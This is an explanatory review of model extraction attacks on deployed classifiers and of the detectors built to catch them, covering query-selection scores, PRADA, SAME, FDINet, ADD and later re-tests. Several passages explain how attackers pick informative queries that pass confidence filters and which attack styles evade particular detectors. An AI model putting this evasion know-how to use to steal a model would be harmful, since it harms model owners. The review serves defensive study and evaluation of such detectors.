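A large Fréchet distance can mean that the queries look fake or that they cover only a small part of ordinary traffic, and the score alone doesn't show which. *CADMA* (2026) makes this criticism of single-number scores for image generators. The usual remedy is to measure precision and recall separately. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) explains that precision measures how close the generated data are to the target, and recall measures how much of the target they cover.

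*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the formulas for the common version. Each reference input has a ball around it that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, with *k* often set to 3. Precision is the share of queries that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of reference inputs that fall inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around the queries instead. The brightness examples give the following results, assuming a large reference set.

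| Measure | Ordinary client | Evenly spread from −0.5 to 0.5 | Half at −1, half at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs flagged singly, out of 100 | about 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MMD² | near 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fréchet distance, squared | about 0.015 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| Precision | near 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | near 100% | about 40% | 0% |

Both odd clients have high precision, because every photograph they sent is realistic, but their recall is low. Low recall is weak evidence against a single client, since an honest client whose camera sits in a tunnel would also send a narrow range of photographs. A client's recall is more informative when the owner compares it with the recall of other individual clients than with that of all traffic combined.

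These measures are also less dependable on real data than the table suggests. An isolated reference picture has a very large ball, so a strange query can land inside it and count as realistic. Two alternatives reduce this problem: density, which counts how many balls each query falls into, and coverage, which is the share of reference inputs whose own ball contains a query. But Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of measures on artificial data with known correct answers, and every pair failed many of the checks. All of them did poorly when two sets differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others, because the matching dimensions hid the difference. Queries that are odd in just one respect could therefore score as more realistic than they are. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a set is realistic in absolute terms.

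### From scores to accusations

Any threshold involves a trade-off between missing attackers and flagging customers. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (the share of attacks that the detector flags) against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve.

A high AUROC can be misleading because it covers every threshold, including ones that no business could use. Suppose that attackers' and customers' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. The detector then catches 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 50% at a rate of 1%, and 22% at a rate of 0.1%. An owner should ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate that the service can tolerate.

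Published figures are easy to misread because research on out-of-distribution detection often reverses the labels. Liu and colleagues treat ordinary inputs as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of strange inputs that pass when 95% of ordinary ones do. Their energy score cut that rate from 51% to 33% on average for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In security terms, the share of strange inputs caught rose from 49% to 67%, with 5% of ordinary inputs flagged.

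For a detector that watches a whole account, the number of queries before the alarm also matters. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that its detector needed 50 queries to raise an alarm on a road-sign model. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to extract a digit classifier, so an alarm at query 50 would have come early in that attack, and one at query 1,000 would have come too late. False alarms also add up as an honest account keeps sending queries, so the false positive rate should cover the whole period the owner watches the account.

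When attackers are rare, even a good detector flags mostly honest accounts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a detector flags 95% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 95 attackers' accounts and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If only 10 of the 100,000 accounts belonged to attackers, the figure would be about 1%.

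The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged accounts to be attackers. If a second detector instead checked the flagged accounts, and it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the accounts flagged twice would be attackers. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a customer with unusual photographs will probably be flagged by both.

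### Honest users who look strange

All of these error rates depend on how well the reference set represents honest users. Training data are the obvious choice, and some detectors use only part of them. Yao and colleagues compare queries with training examples that the victim model classifies with high confidence, which they take to represent benign queries. But these are also the clearest examples, and people may use a classifier because their picture is unclear.

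The reference set is also finite, so a different sample could have led to a different verdict. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* by repeatedly resampling the reference set. If a score measures distance to the nearest class average, resampling gives it a standard deviation *s* of roughly σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of that class in the query's direction and *n* is its number of reference examples. (Some detectors add a second term for the distance to the data as a whole.) The probability that the verdict flips is then about Φ(−*m*/*s*), where *m* is the score's distance from the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

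One of their datasets contains pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion, with between 80 and 4,693 reference examples each. Suppose that σ is 1 and a query scores 0.1 beyond the threshold. The verdict would flip about 19% of the time for the rarest lesion and almost never for the most common. A doctor who sends pictures of rare lesions therefore gets the least stable verdicts, even if every picture is genuine. The size of the score doesn't indicate this instability, since Lee and Kang found that 9 of 11 common scores tended to be higher where the verdict was more stable.

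Ordinary traffic also changes over time. Li and colleagues call shifts between training and deployment the norm, as when hospitals use different scanners or speakers have different accents. A useful model should cope with these shifts, so a detector shouldn't flag them all. One popular way to improve detection is to train the model to be unsure about strange pictures, but when Li and colleagues tried it, accuracy on altered versions of ordinary pictures fell by more than 10%. An owner can instead refresh the reference set from recent traffic, but that traffic may include an attacker's queries, which would then help to define what is ordinary.

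Finally, a small distance from a real image doesn't prove that a query is realistic. The attack by Papernot and colleagues makes a real digit look grainy by shifting each pixel up or down by a fixed amount. Brightening every pixel by that amount produces an image just as far from the original, provided no pixel reaches the end of its range, but the digit looks brighter rather than grainy. More elaborate comparisons can have the same weakness. In *SAME*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to rebuild ordinary images and expected it to do badly on attack queries, but it rebuilt slightly altered real images about as well as ordinary ones.

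## How is the informativeness of a query measured?

Attackers can't know in advance how much the answer to a query will improve the surrogate, so they choose queries using scores that predict the improvement. After the attack, researchers can test the surrogate directly in several ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions.

### Scoring a query before sending it

Most predictive scores measure how unsure the surrogate is about an input. If the surrogate gives the classes probabilities *p*₁ to *p_K*, the entropy of its prediction is

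*H* = −Σ_*c* *p_c* log₂ *p_c*

in bits. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1 bit, and (0.99, 0.01) has about 0.08. In the example of the lender's secret threshold, approval and refusal are equally likely at every step of bisection, so each answer is worth one bit, and ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 intervals. An answer that the attacker could already predict is worth nothing.

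Two simpler scores are also common. Least confidence is one minus the largest probability. Margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, so a small margin means the surrogate is unsure. With two classes, all three scores rank queries in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree:

| Surrogate's probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
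| B: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.57 bits |
| C: 0.5, and 0.05 for each of ten other classes | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.66 bits |

An attacker would send A if ranking by margin, B if ranking by least confidence, and C if ranking by entropy. The answer to A helps place the boundary between two particular classes. The surrogate has only a weak guess about C.

Calculating these scores uses none of the query budget because the attacker runs the surrogate on their own computer. To copy kernel support vector machines, classifiers whose boundaries can curve, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random points, ran them all through the surrogate, and sent the victim only the one closest to the surrogate's boundary. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues found boundary points by line search, which takes several victim queries per point. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report a 5-fold to 224-fold improvement.

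### Asking several surrogates

A surrogate's prediction may be uncertain because its training data included too few similar examples, or because the input is ambiguous and more examples wouldn't help. An attacker can try to separate these cases by training a committee of surrogates on the same answers, each from a different random start, and looking for inputs on which their predictions differ.

Expected information gain puts a number on this. If each member of the committee is equally likely to be right, the gain is

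entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose one member predicts (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.01, 0.99). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's entropy is 0.08 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits. The victim's answer will almost certainly show which member is wrong. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the gain is zero, because neither answer would favour one member over the other.

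The formula treats a 50/50 prediction as meaning that the answer is random, with both labels equally likely. That suits human labellers, but a deployed classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same query. Two surrogates that both predict (0.5, 0.5) may just lack the same information, in which case training on the answer could improve both, and the formula undervalues the query.

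Choosing queries by a committee's disagreement can also lead the attacker to meaningless inputs. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues made of their clothing classifier disagreed far more on random noise than on test pictures, so an attacker looking for disagreement would query noise. A common remedy in active learning is to multiply the uncertainty score by a measure of how typical the input is. This also makes the queries look more ordinary, but the attacker needs some real data to know what is typical.

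### Choosing a batch

Adding up the scores of single queries can overstate how informative they are together. The hundred inputs with the highest entropy may be near-copies of one ambiguous picture, each providing one bit of information on its own but little more than one bit in total.

K-center selection spreads out a batch by choosing inputs so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen one. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) combines diversity with entropy and likely disagreement between the surrogate and the victim. The attack selects the candidates with the highest entropy, groups them by how the entropy would change if the input changed slightly, and keeps examples near the centre of each group. The attacker can't measure disagreement without sending the queries, so the attack then finds past queries on which the surrogate still does badly and sends the remaining candidates closest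 to them.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found some evidence that diversity can matter more than closeness to the boundary. They studied APIs that return each answer with a counterfactual explanation, a similar input that would have received a different answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that an income £2,000 higher would have led to approval. They trained surrogates either on the nearest possible counterfactuals, which lie right at the boundary, or on rougher ones from a heuristic search. The rougher ones produced better copies, which they attribute to the greater variety of these counterfactuals, since they did not all lie next to a boundary.

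The balance of answers also affects how much a batch of queries reveals. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, consider a victim whose boundary is a plane through the origin. Queries spread evenly over a cube centred on the origin drew a balanced mix of both answers, and the surrogate matched the victim on 92% of test inputs. Queries from a cube off to one side drew mostly one answer, and the surrogate matched on 90%. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to this balance, but the owner's defence also differed between the two cases, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

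### When the informative query is also the suspicious one

An owner who watches for low-confidence queries measures almost the same thing as an attacker who looks for high-entropy ones. If the victim and the surrogate both predict (0.5, 0.5) for a query, it has the highest possible entropy for two classes and the lowest possible maximum softmax probability. If both predict (0.99, 0.01), the query easily passes a confidence filter but has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so it ranks low for the attacker.

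With two classes, entropy always falls as the larger probability rises, so ranking queries by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by suspicion. If the owner flags every query with a maximum probability below 0.9, a query that passes can have at most 0.47 bits of entropy. With more classes, entropy can rise without the maximum probability falling. Queries A and C in the table have the same maximum probability, so the filter treats them alike, although C has more than twice the entropy.

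This assumes that the two models give the same probabilities. In practice, the attacker computes entropy on the surrogate and the owner computes confidence on the victim. Early in an attack, the surrogate may have high entropy on a clear photograph of a stop sign that the victim classifies with 99% confidence, so the query is informative without looking suspicious. As the surrogate improves, its entropy on clear photographs falls, and the inputs where its entropy is still high lie increasingly near the victim's decision boundary. The conflict should therefore be worst for an attacker who wants a very close copy.

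### Testing the finished copy

The simplest measures after an attack are the extracted model's accuracy on the task and its agreement with the victim. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn that an extracted model can have high accuracy but low agreement when the two models generalise differently.

On the same test set, these measures can differ only on inputs where the victim is wrong, so the gap between them can't exceed the victim's error rate. The house-number victim that Jagielski and colleagues copied had an error rate of 2.6%, and the gap for their 250-query copy was only 0.6 percentage points. For a victim with 70% accuracy, the gap could be as large as 30 points.

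Agreement also has a practical ceiling. In the clothing-picture experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's random starting weights and order of training examples, but the two models still agreed on only 93.7% of test pictures. The remaining randomness came from the graphics hardware. Near that ceiling, a difference of a percentage point or two between query strategies may reflect chance variation in training more than better queries.

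Larger disagreements can occur on inputs that the test set doesn't contain. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above £40,000, and gives the same answer to everyone who reaches the same end point. Suppose a lender's tree has a branch for applicants under 21 with very high incomes. It covers 15% of the possible combinations of age and income but only 0.1% of real applicants. A copy that lacks this branch and gets every case in it wrong can still agree with the tree on 99.9% of real applicants, but on only 85% of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space.

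Uniform sampling can mislead in the opposite direction when a branch covers little of the input space but contains many customers. Khouna and colleagues measured agreement on both test data and 3,000 uniformly drawn inputs, and found the same trends. Oksuz and colleagues prefer to include the uniform test when researchers claim to have recovered the whole function.

Even perfect agreement on a sample doesn't prove that two models are the same. If they match on 3,000 random inputs, the attacker can be 95% confident that they differ on less than 0.1% of the input space. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero everywhere except on a tiny fraction of inputs. With three relevant features that each take 256 values, that fraction can be one in 16.8 million, and 3,000 random inputs would have about a 0.02% chance of including one with a nonzero output.

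Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two neural networks agree on every input is NP-hard, even when both sets of parameters are known, so no known method is fast in every case. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) therefore also uses a weaker standard that is simple to check, which allows the outputs to differ by more than a small tolerance on one input in a billion.

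For decision trees, an attacker can do better than sampling if the API returns counterfactuals. In the attack by Khouna and colleagues, the attacker requests the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region of the input space. If one exists, it reveals a threshold, and the attacker splits the region there. If none exists, the victim gives the same answer throughout the region. Once this is true of every region, the copy is provably equivalent to the victim.

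### Probabilities and further attacks

Agreement compares only the labels. If the victim predicts (0.6, 0.4) and the copy predicts (0.9, 0.1), they agree, although the copy is far more confident. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. With *p* for the victim's probabilities and *q* for the copy's, it is

*D* = Σ_*c* *p_c* log₂( *p_c* / *q_c* )

which gives 0.45 bits here. If instead the victim predicts (0.51, 0.49) and the copy (0.49, 0.51), the labels differ but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. So the two measures can rank copies in opposite orders. Karmakar and Basu argue for matching distributions because they expect a copy that does so to be useful for many purposes, including further attacks.

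An attacker who wants the copy for a further attack can measure success by carrying out that attack. Jagielski and colleagues expect more adversarial examples to transfer when agreement between the copy and the original is high. But transfer depends on agreement on slightly altered inputs, so a high score on the ordinary test set is weak evidence of it.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the victim's training data, can give yet another result. In one of Karmakar and Basu's comparisons, a copy with 56% accuracy reproduced 94% of the membership results obtained from the victim, while another copy with 41% accuracy reproduced 95%.

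### Counting the queries

These measures of the finished copy show how informative the queries were only when they are reported with the number of queries. A single final score can hide whether a method saves ten queries or millions. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against the number of queries throughout the attack and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same agreement.

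An example from their review shows how much the choice of comparison matters. MEGEX is a data-free attack on APIs that return gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed. On CIFAR-10, the version without gradients reached 81.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. With gradients, the attack reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 91.6% after 20 million. Gradients therefore add about 10 points of accuracy for the same number of queries, or cut the queries needed for the same accuracy to an eighth, and a curve of accuracy against queries shows both effects.

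A fair comparison of inputs has to hold everything else constant, including the kind of answer the API returns. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned labels. The difference came from what the API returned, so it is little evidence of which inputs were well chosen. Oksuz and colleagues also want researchers to state what they count as a query, because some explanation methods run the victim model many times to answer one request.

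Query counts are also hard to compare across victim models, since some are harder to copy. Khouna and colleagues address this with a competitive ratio, which is the number of queries an attack needs divided by the number needed by an attacker who already knew the model. By their analysis, that attacker would need 21 queries for a tree with ten thresholds. If the thresholds are split evenly between two features, the paper's attack needs at most 71 queries, a ratio of 3.4. If each threshold applies to a different feature, it may need 2,047, a ratio of 97. They prove that no other attack that divides up the input space can guarantee a better ratio, so the larger count reflects a harder tree rather than poorly chosen queries.

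### The Model Privacy framework

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, turn the curve of error against queries into a formal measure of an attack. Their starting point is the necessary stealing sample size, *n*(ε), the smallest number of queries for which the copy's expected error is at most ε. They then compare the cost of stealing the model with the cost of learning it from ordinary data:

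attack strength = lim inf as ε → 0 of ( *n*_nature(ε) × *c*_nature ) / ( *n*_steal(ε) × *c*_steal )

Here *c* is the cost of one example, either collected from the world or bought from the owner as an answer to a query. The limit is taken as the attacker demands an ever closer copy. Stealing is cheaper if the strength is above 1, and Wang and colleagues call an attack potent if the strength is infinite.

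An attacker can copy an undefended linear function exactly with a fixed number of queries, because the victim's answers contain no noise. Real-world data are noisy, so the squared error of a function learned from *n* examples falls roughly as 1/*n*, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 100 times as many examples.

The advantage also appears with *k*-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts by averaging the answers to the *k* closest queries. For functions of *d* features that can't change faster than a fixed rate, learning from the world to within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−(*d*+2)/2) examples, while stealing takes at most on the order of ε^(−*d*/2) queries. The ratio is at least on the order of 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so this attack is potent as well. But a potent attack may still take too many queries to be practical. With ten features and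 an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these formulas give a trillion examples and 10 billion queries.

Wang and colleagues also define worst-case measures for each side, for a fixed number of queries *n*:

privacy level = min over attacks, max over victim models, of the copy's expected error

stealing error = max over victim models and defences, of the copy's expected error

A defence's privacy level is the error of the best attack from a stated collection, measured on the model that is hardest for that attack to copy. An attack's stealing error is its largest error against any of the models and defences considered. For any single pair of attack and defence, the two quantities are equal if both sides measure error in the same way. But an attacker may want a language model for only one task, while the owner measures error over every possible input. The owner could then record a high privacy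 level even though the attacker got a good copy for that task.

The framework's definitions allow an attacker to choose each query based on earlier answers, but its main theorems assume that attackers and honest users draw their queries independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a detector that looks only at the queries can't distinguish attackers from honest users. The attacks are still effective because their advantage comes from the victim's noise-free answers, not from unusual inputs. The theorems therefore can't show how much more an attacker would gain by sending more unusual queries, or how much sooner the owner would detect the attack.

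## How do detectors tell extraction from ordinary use, and how well?

Some detectors check each query separately, while others, called stream detectors, check a client's whole sequence of queries. Papers that propose a detector often report that it catches more than 90% of attacks, and some report no false alarms. Most of these results date from 2017 to 2023, and some of the detectors did much worse in later tests by other researchers. The original tests were also easier than protecting a real service, mainly because the researchers had to simulate honest customers.

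### Judging each query separately

The road-sign filter by Atli and colleagues worked because the attacker's pictures came from outside the victim's domain, but the filter largely failed on a model of everyday objects. They conclude that an attacker with enough unlabelled data from the victim's own distribution is virtually undetectable. Later detectors that check queries individually use more elaborate scores, but they also depend on attack queries looking different from the victim's training data.

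SAME, the detector by Xie and colleagues, scores a query by how badly a network rebuilds it. The network learns by restoring pictures from the victim's training set that have parts hidden. To catch the slightly altered pictures that it rebuilds well, SAME also uses an auxiliary model, which learns to give the victim's answers from the rebuilt pictures. On altered pictures, the two models' answers tend to differ. The anomaly score combines both errors:

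*S*(*x*) = α‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − α)‖*V*(*x*) − *A*(*x̂*)‖²

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt picture, *V* and *A* are the probabilities from the victim and auxiliary models, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Xie and colleagues tested SAME on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The three attacks used real pictures from another collection (Knockoff Nets), altered training pictures (Papernot and colleagues) or generated pictures (Truong and colleagues). When the threshold was set to catch 95% of attack queries, SAME also flagged 1.3%, 27% and 0% of the ordinary digits, respectively. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 44%, 57% and 13% of ordinary queries. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text reports better results for CIFAR-10, including an AUROC of 92.5% against Knockoff Nets where the table has 84.0%.

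The experiment behind the 1.3% figure can't show whether SAME detects extraction or only digits that don't come from MNIST. The attacker's queries were also genuine handwritten digits, from a collection called EMNIST, and SAME flagged 95% of them while flagging almost none of the MNIST digits. A customer whose scanner produced pictures like EMNIST's would have had nearly every query flagged.

FDINet, by Yao and colleagues, has a similar problem. When the victim model labels a query "stop sign", FDINet compares the query with 20 stop-sign photographs from the training set that the victim classifies with high confidence. It measures the distance between the query's features and each photograph's at five layers of the network, which gives 100 distances. A small classifier uses these to decide whether the query looks like an attack, and FDINet raises an alarm if the share of suspicious queries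 in a batch is above a threshold.

The voting matters because decisions on single queries are unreliable. On road signs, the classifier marked up to 44% of honest queries as suspicious on average, compared with about 96% of attack queries. For batches of 50 queries, the threshold for flagging a batch was 77% of its queries marked suspicious, so one unusual photograph had little effect. Across four image tasks and six attacks, FDINet caught between 80% and 100% of attack batches of this size and flagged at most 4.1% of honest ones.

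However, the small classifier needs examples of suspicious queries to learn from. For three of the four tasks, Yao and colleagues took these examples from the same collection that two of the attacks used, although the pictures were different. For road signs, the collection was Chinese, while the victim model had learned from German signs. FDINet caught every Knockoff Nets batch in that test, but it had learned to treat Chinese road signs as attacks. On faces, where the examples came from a different collection than the attacks used, it still caught 84% of Knockoff Nets batches, so the shared source doesn't explain all of its success.

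### PRADA's test of distances

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to avoid assumptions about what honest queries look like. It considers only how far each query is from the client's earlier ones:

1. The victim labels the new query, for example as a stop sign.
2. PRADA measures the distance from this query to each stored query with the same label from the same client. It adds the smallest of these distances to a list, *D*. (The first query in each class has nothing to compare with, so PRADA just stores it.)
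3. If the smallest distance is large enough, PRADA stores the query for later comparisons. The cutoff is the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances for queries already stored in that class, and it never falls.
4. Once *D* contains more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers, which are values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
5. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic *W* on the remaining distances and raises an alarm if *W* is below a threshold δ.

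The statistic measures how closely a set of numbers follows a normal distribution:

*W* = ( Σ_*i* *a_i* *x*_(*i*) )² / Σ_*i* ( *x_i* − *x̄* )²

Here *x*_(*i*) is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average distance, and the constants *a_i* depend on the expected sorted values of a normal sample. A perfect match gives 1. In a large sample, distances spread evenly over a range give about 0.955, and distances split equally between two values give about 0.64.

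PRADA relies on an honest client's distances being roughly normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues support this by noting that the distance between two random points in a bounded space is close to normal. But PRADA uses the distance to the nearest stored query, which is a different quantity, so their plots are stronger support. The distances for benchmark pictures formed a rough bell shape, while those for attack queries had spikes because each altered picture lay at a fixed distance from the picture it came from.

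The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA raised an alarm. T-RND is a variant of the altered-picture attack that pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen class, and Color is another attack that Juuti and colleagues devised.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.90 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures (Papernot and colleagues) | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
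| T-RND | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| Color | not tested | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Line search (Tramèr and colleagues) | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, without image sequences |

On the digits, lowering δ to 0.95 delayed the alarm for T-RND to 140 queries and left the other results unchanged.

PRADA usually raised the alarm soon after the attacker started sending synthetic queries. The first 100 queries against the digit model and about the first 430 against the road-sign model were real pictures. The line-search attack began with 5,000 pictures of random pixels, which raised no alarm. Juuti and colleagues counted clients who sent only random pixels as honest. Yet random inputs were enough for Truong and colleagues to copy a house-number model fairly well.

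PRADA missed T-RND on road signs at the two lower thresholds because the attack changed each picture so much that the distances between its queries resembled those between real road signs. Raising the threshold, δ, to 0.94 caught the attack but caused many false alarms on image sequences simulating a car approaching 207 road signs, with 30 pictures of each. Distances were small between pictures of the same sign and large between pictures of different signs, so they weren't normally distributed. Cars are an obvious use for a road-sign model, and Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

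The zero false positive rates are also weaker evidence than they appear. Juuti and colleagues simulated 15 honest clients for each model, not counting the image sequences, and used the results to find the highest δ that gave no false alarms, so the false positive rate on those clients had to be zero. Even if they had fixed δ in advance, no alarms among 15 independent clients would be consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 18% of honest accounts.

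The 0.6% rate is the share of 50-query chunks that contained an alarm, and each client's 6,000 queries made up 120 chunks. If alarms were independent, about half of all clients would have at least one. Alarms probably cluster, because PRADA keeps testing the same growing list of distances, so fewer clients would be affected.

### Watching the decision boundary

A stream detector can instead look for the behaviour that makes queries informative. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) borrowed such a method from digital watermarking, which hides identifying patterns in pictures and other media. Someone trying to remove a watermark may repeatedly query the software that detects it, much as an attacker uses bisection to find a lender's threshold. In both cases, an unusual number of queries land close to the decision boundary.

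Their monitor protects decision trees. It draws a narrow strip, called a security margin, along the boundaries of each leaf, a region where the tree gives one answer. The strip's width depends on how the training data are distributed there. For each leaf, the monitor calculates the share of the client's queries that fall inside the strip, then averages these shares over all leaves. It signals an attack if the average exceeds 0.3.

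Averaging over leaves gives a different result from counting all queries together. Suppose a client sends 100 queries to one leaf, 10 of them in the margin, and 10 queries to another, 8 of them in the margin. Only 16% of all the queries are in a margin, but the average over the two leaves is 0.45, so the monitor raises an alarm. This makes it harder for a client to hide a search in one leaf by sending many innocent queries to another. However, a few borderline queries in a rarely visited leaf can also greatly raise an honest customer's average.

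Quiring and colleagues tested the monitor on five small datasets, with decision trees that averaged about 5 to 89 leaves. Without the monitor, an attack by Tramèr and colleagues recovered every leaf in 108 to 9,615 queries. When the monitor blocked the attacker at the first alarm, the attacker had sent 38 to 978 queries and recovered 9% to 20% of the leaves. Honest query sequences never scored above 0.2.

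The researchers drew those honest sequences from the half of each dataset they had kept out of training, and repeated the test five times. The test didn't include anyone like the refused loan applicant who keeps resubmitting better figures. The method also relies on boundaries that are easy to describe, and Juuti and colleagues argue that it doesn't extend to deep neural networks, whose boundaries are highly non-linear.

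Extraction Monitor, which Kesarwani and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures informativeness more directly. It trains a local copy of the victim on each client's queries and answers, and warns the owner when that copy becomes too good. But when Yao and colleagues tested this approach, an owner using it alone would have suspected the wrong clients, because honest clients received high scores for their informative images while two attacks that used generators received low ones.

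### Comparing an account with a reference

Other stream detectors summarise an account's queries and compare the summary with what the owner expects. *HODA* (2021) scores how hard each query is for the victim model and keeps a histogram of these scores for each account. It compares this histogram with one for ordinary samples, and sets its alarm threshold by repeatedly drawing random sequences of ordinary samples. HODA doesn't need examples of attacks, and it stores the histogram instead of the queries.

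The reference histogram is based on the assumption that ordinary customers draw their queries at random from the victim's data distribution. A customer who uses the model only for difficult cases would have a histogram weighted towards hard samples, even if every query was genuine. For example, a hospital might send a skin-lesion model only the pictures its doctors disagree about.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) presents VarDetect, which also monitors each user's queries continuously and needs no attack data. The paper reports that VarDetect raised alarms for all three types of attack then in the literature, which used real, altered or synthetic pictures. It also reports that VarDetect either stopped two kinds of attacker who adapted to it or forced them to send more innocuous queries.

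SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, detects extraction by measuring how similar queries are to one another. It does this with an encoder, a network that converts pictures into lists of features, trained on adversarial examples. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the detector relies on extraction queries having a different pattern of similarities from ordinary ones. It is suited to catching attacks that make many versions of the same picture, but an attacker who sends a varied collection of real photographs leaves fewer close matches.

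Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, compare an account's recent queries with the training data for each class separately. Their detector, called ADD, keeps the features of the latest *N* queries from each account and groups them by the label the victim gave. For each group, it calculates the squared Fréchet distance *d_c* between the queries and the training examples of that class. The score for the account is

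Σ_*c* ( *n_c* / *N* ) × *d_c*

where *n_c* is the number of recent queries in class *c*. If an account's last eight queries contain six cats and two trucks, the distance for cats makes up three quarters of the weight and the distance for trucks one quarter.

Comparing classes separately helps protect customers with narrow interests from being mistaken for attackers. If all classes were compared together, a firm that sends only ordinary images of trucks would look unusual against a training set that also contains cats, frogs and aeroplanes. Mei and colleagues tried a version that compared all classes together, and it performed poorly when honest customers sent only a few classes.

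They compared ADD with PRADA and with two scores for single queries, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. The table gives the share of attack queries each method caught when it flagged 5% of honest ones, whereas the paper reports the share that passed. USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, served as traffic from honest customers of the MNIST model.

| Honest queries | Attack queries | Maximum probability | Energy | PRADA | ADD, with *N* in brackets |
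|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 95% | 98% | 4% | 100% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66% | 65% | 4% | 100% (8) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 89% (256) |
| USPS, all ten digits | Clothing | 43% | 47% | 0% | 92% (16) |
| USPS, three digits | Clothing | 42% | 46% | 75% | 86% (16) |

The USPS rows are the most useful, because honest customers rarely send images from the same source as the training data. ADD still did well there, although it missed 8% to 14% of the clothing images sent to a digit classifier, a mismatch that a person would notice immediately. The detection rate of the single-query scores fell by about half.

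But the comparison favours ADD, because ADD bases each decision on several queries from an account while the other two scores use only one. On CIFAR-10, the energy score had an AUROC of about 90% against CIFAR-100 queries. If the scores were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, averaging eight of them would raise the AUROC to 99.99%. The table therefore doesn't show how much of ADD's advantage comes from its formula and how much from using more queries. The poor results for the version without separate classes suggest that the formula helps when customers have narrow interests.

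ADD also assumes that honest queries are more similar overall to the training data than attack queries are, which Mei and colleagues call their fundamental assumption. They argue that an attacker with plenty of data from the right distribution has no need to steal a model, but that attacker may still need labels, which can be expensive even when unlabeled data is cheap. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, for example, had the victim's pictures of house numbers but not their labels. ADD would have little chance of noticing such an attacker, because the queries would be the reference data themselves.

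### Later tests of the earlier detectors

PRADA's results in the table are far worse than those its inventors reported, partly because the attacks were different. Mei and colleagues used real pictures from other collections, and the distances between these pictures have no artificial spikes. PRADA's ability to rank attack queries above honest ones also depended on what honest clients sent. Against the same clothing pictures, its AUROC was 35% when honest clients sent all ten USPS digits and 97% when they sent three. An AUROC below 50% means that honest queries generally looked more suspicious than attacks.

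Yao and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared PRADA and SEAT with FDINet. For road signs, they judged batches of 500 queries and measured the share of batches that each detector flagged:

| Source of the batches | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures (Papernot and colleagues) | 97% | 74% | 88% |
| T-RND | 97% | 77% | 87% |
| Real pictures, Knockoff Nets | 0% | 65% | 100% |
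| Real pictures, ActiveThief | 1% | 55% | 95% |
| Generator (Truong and colleagues) | 1% | 89% | 100% |
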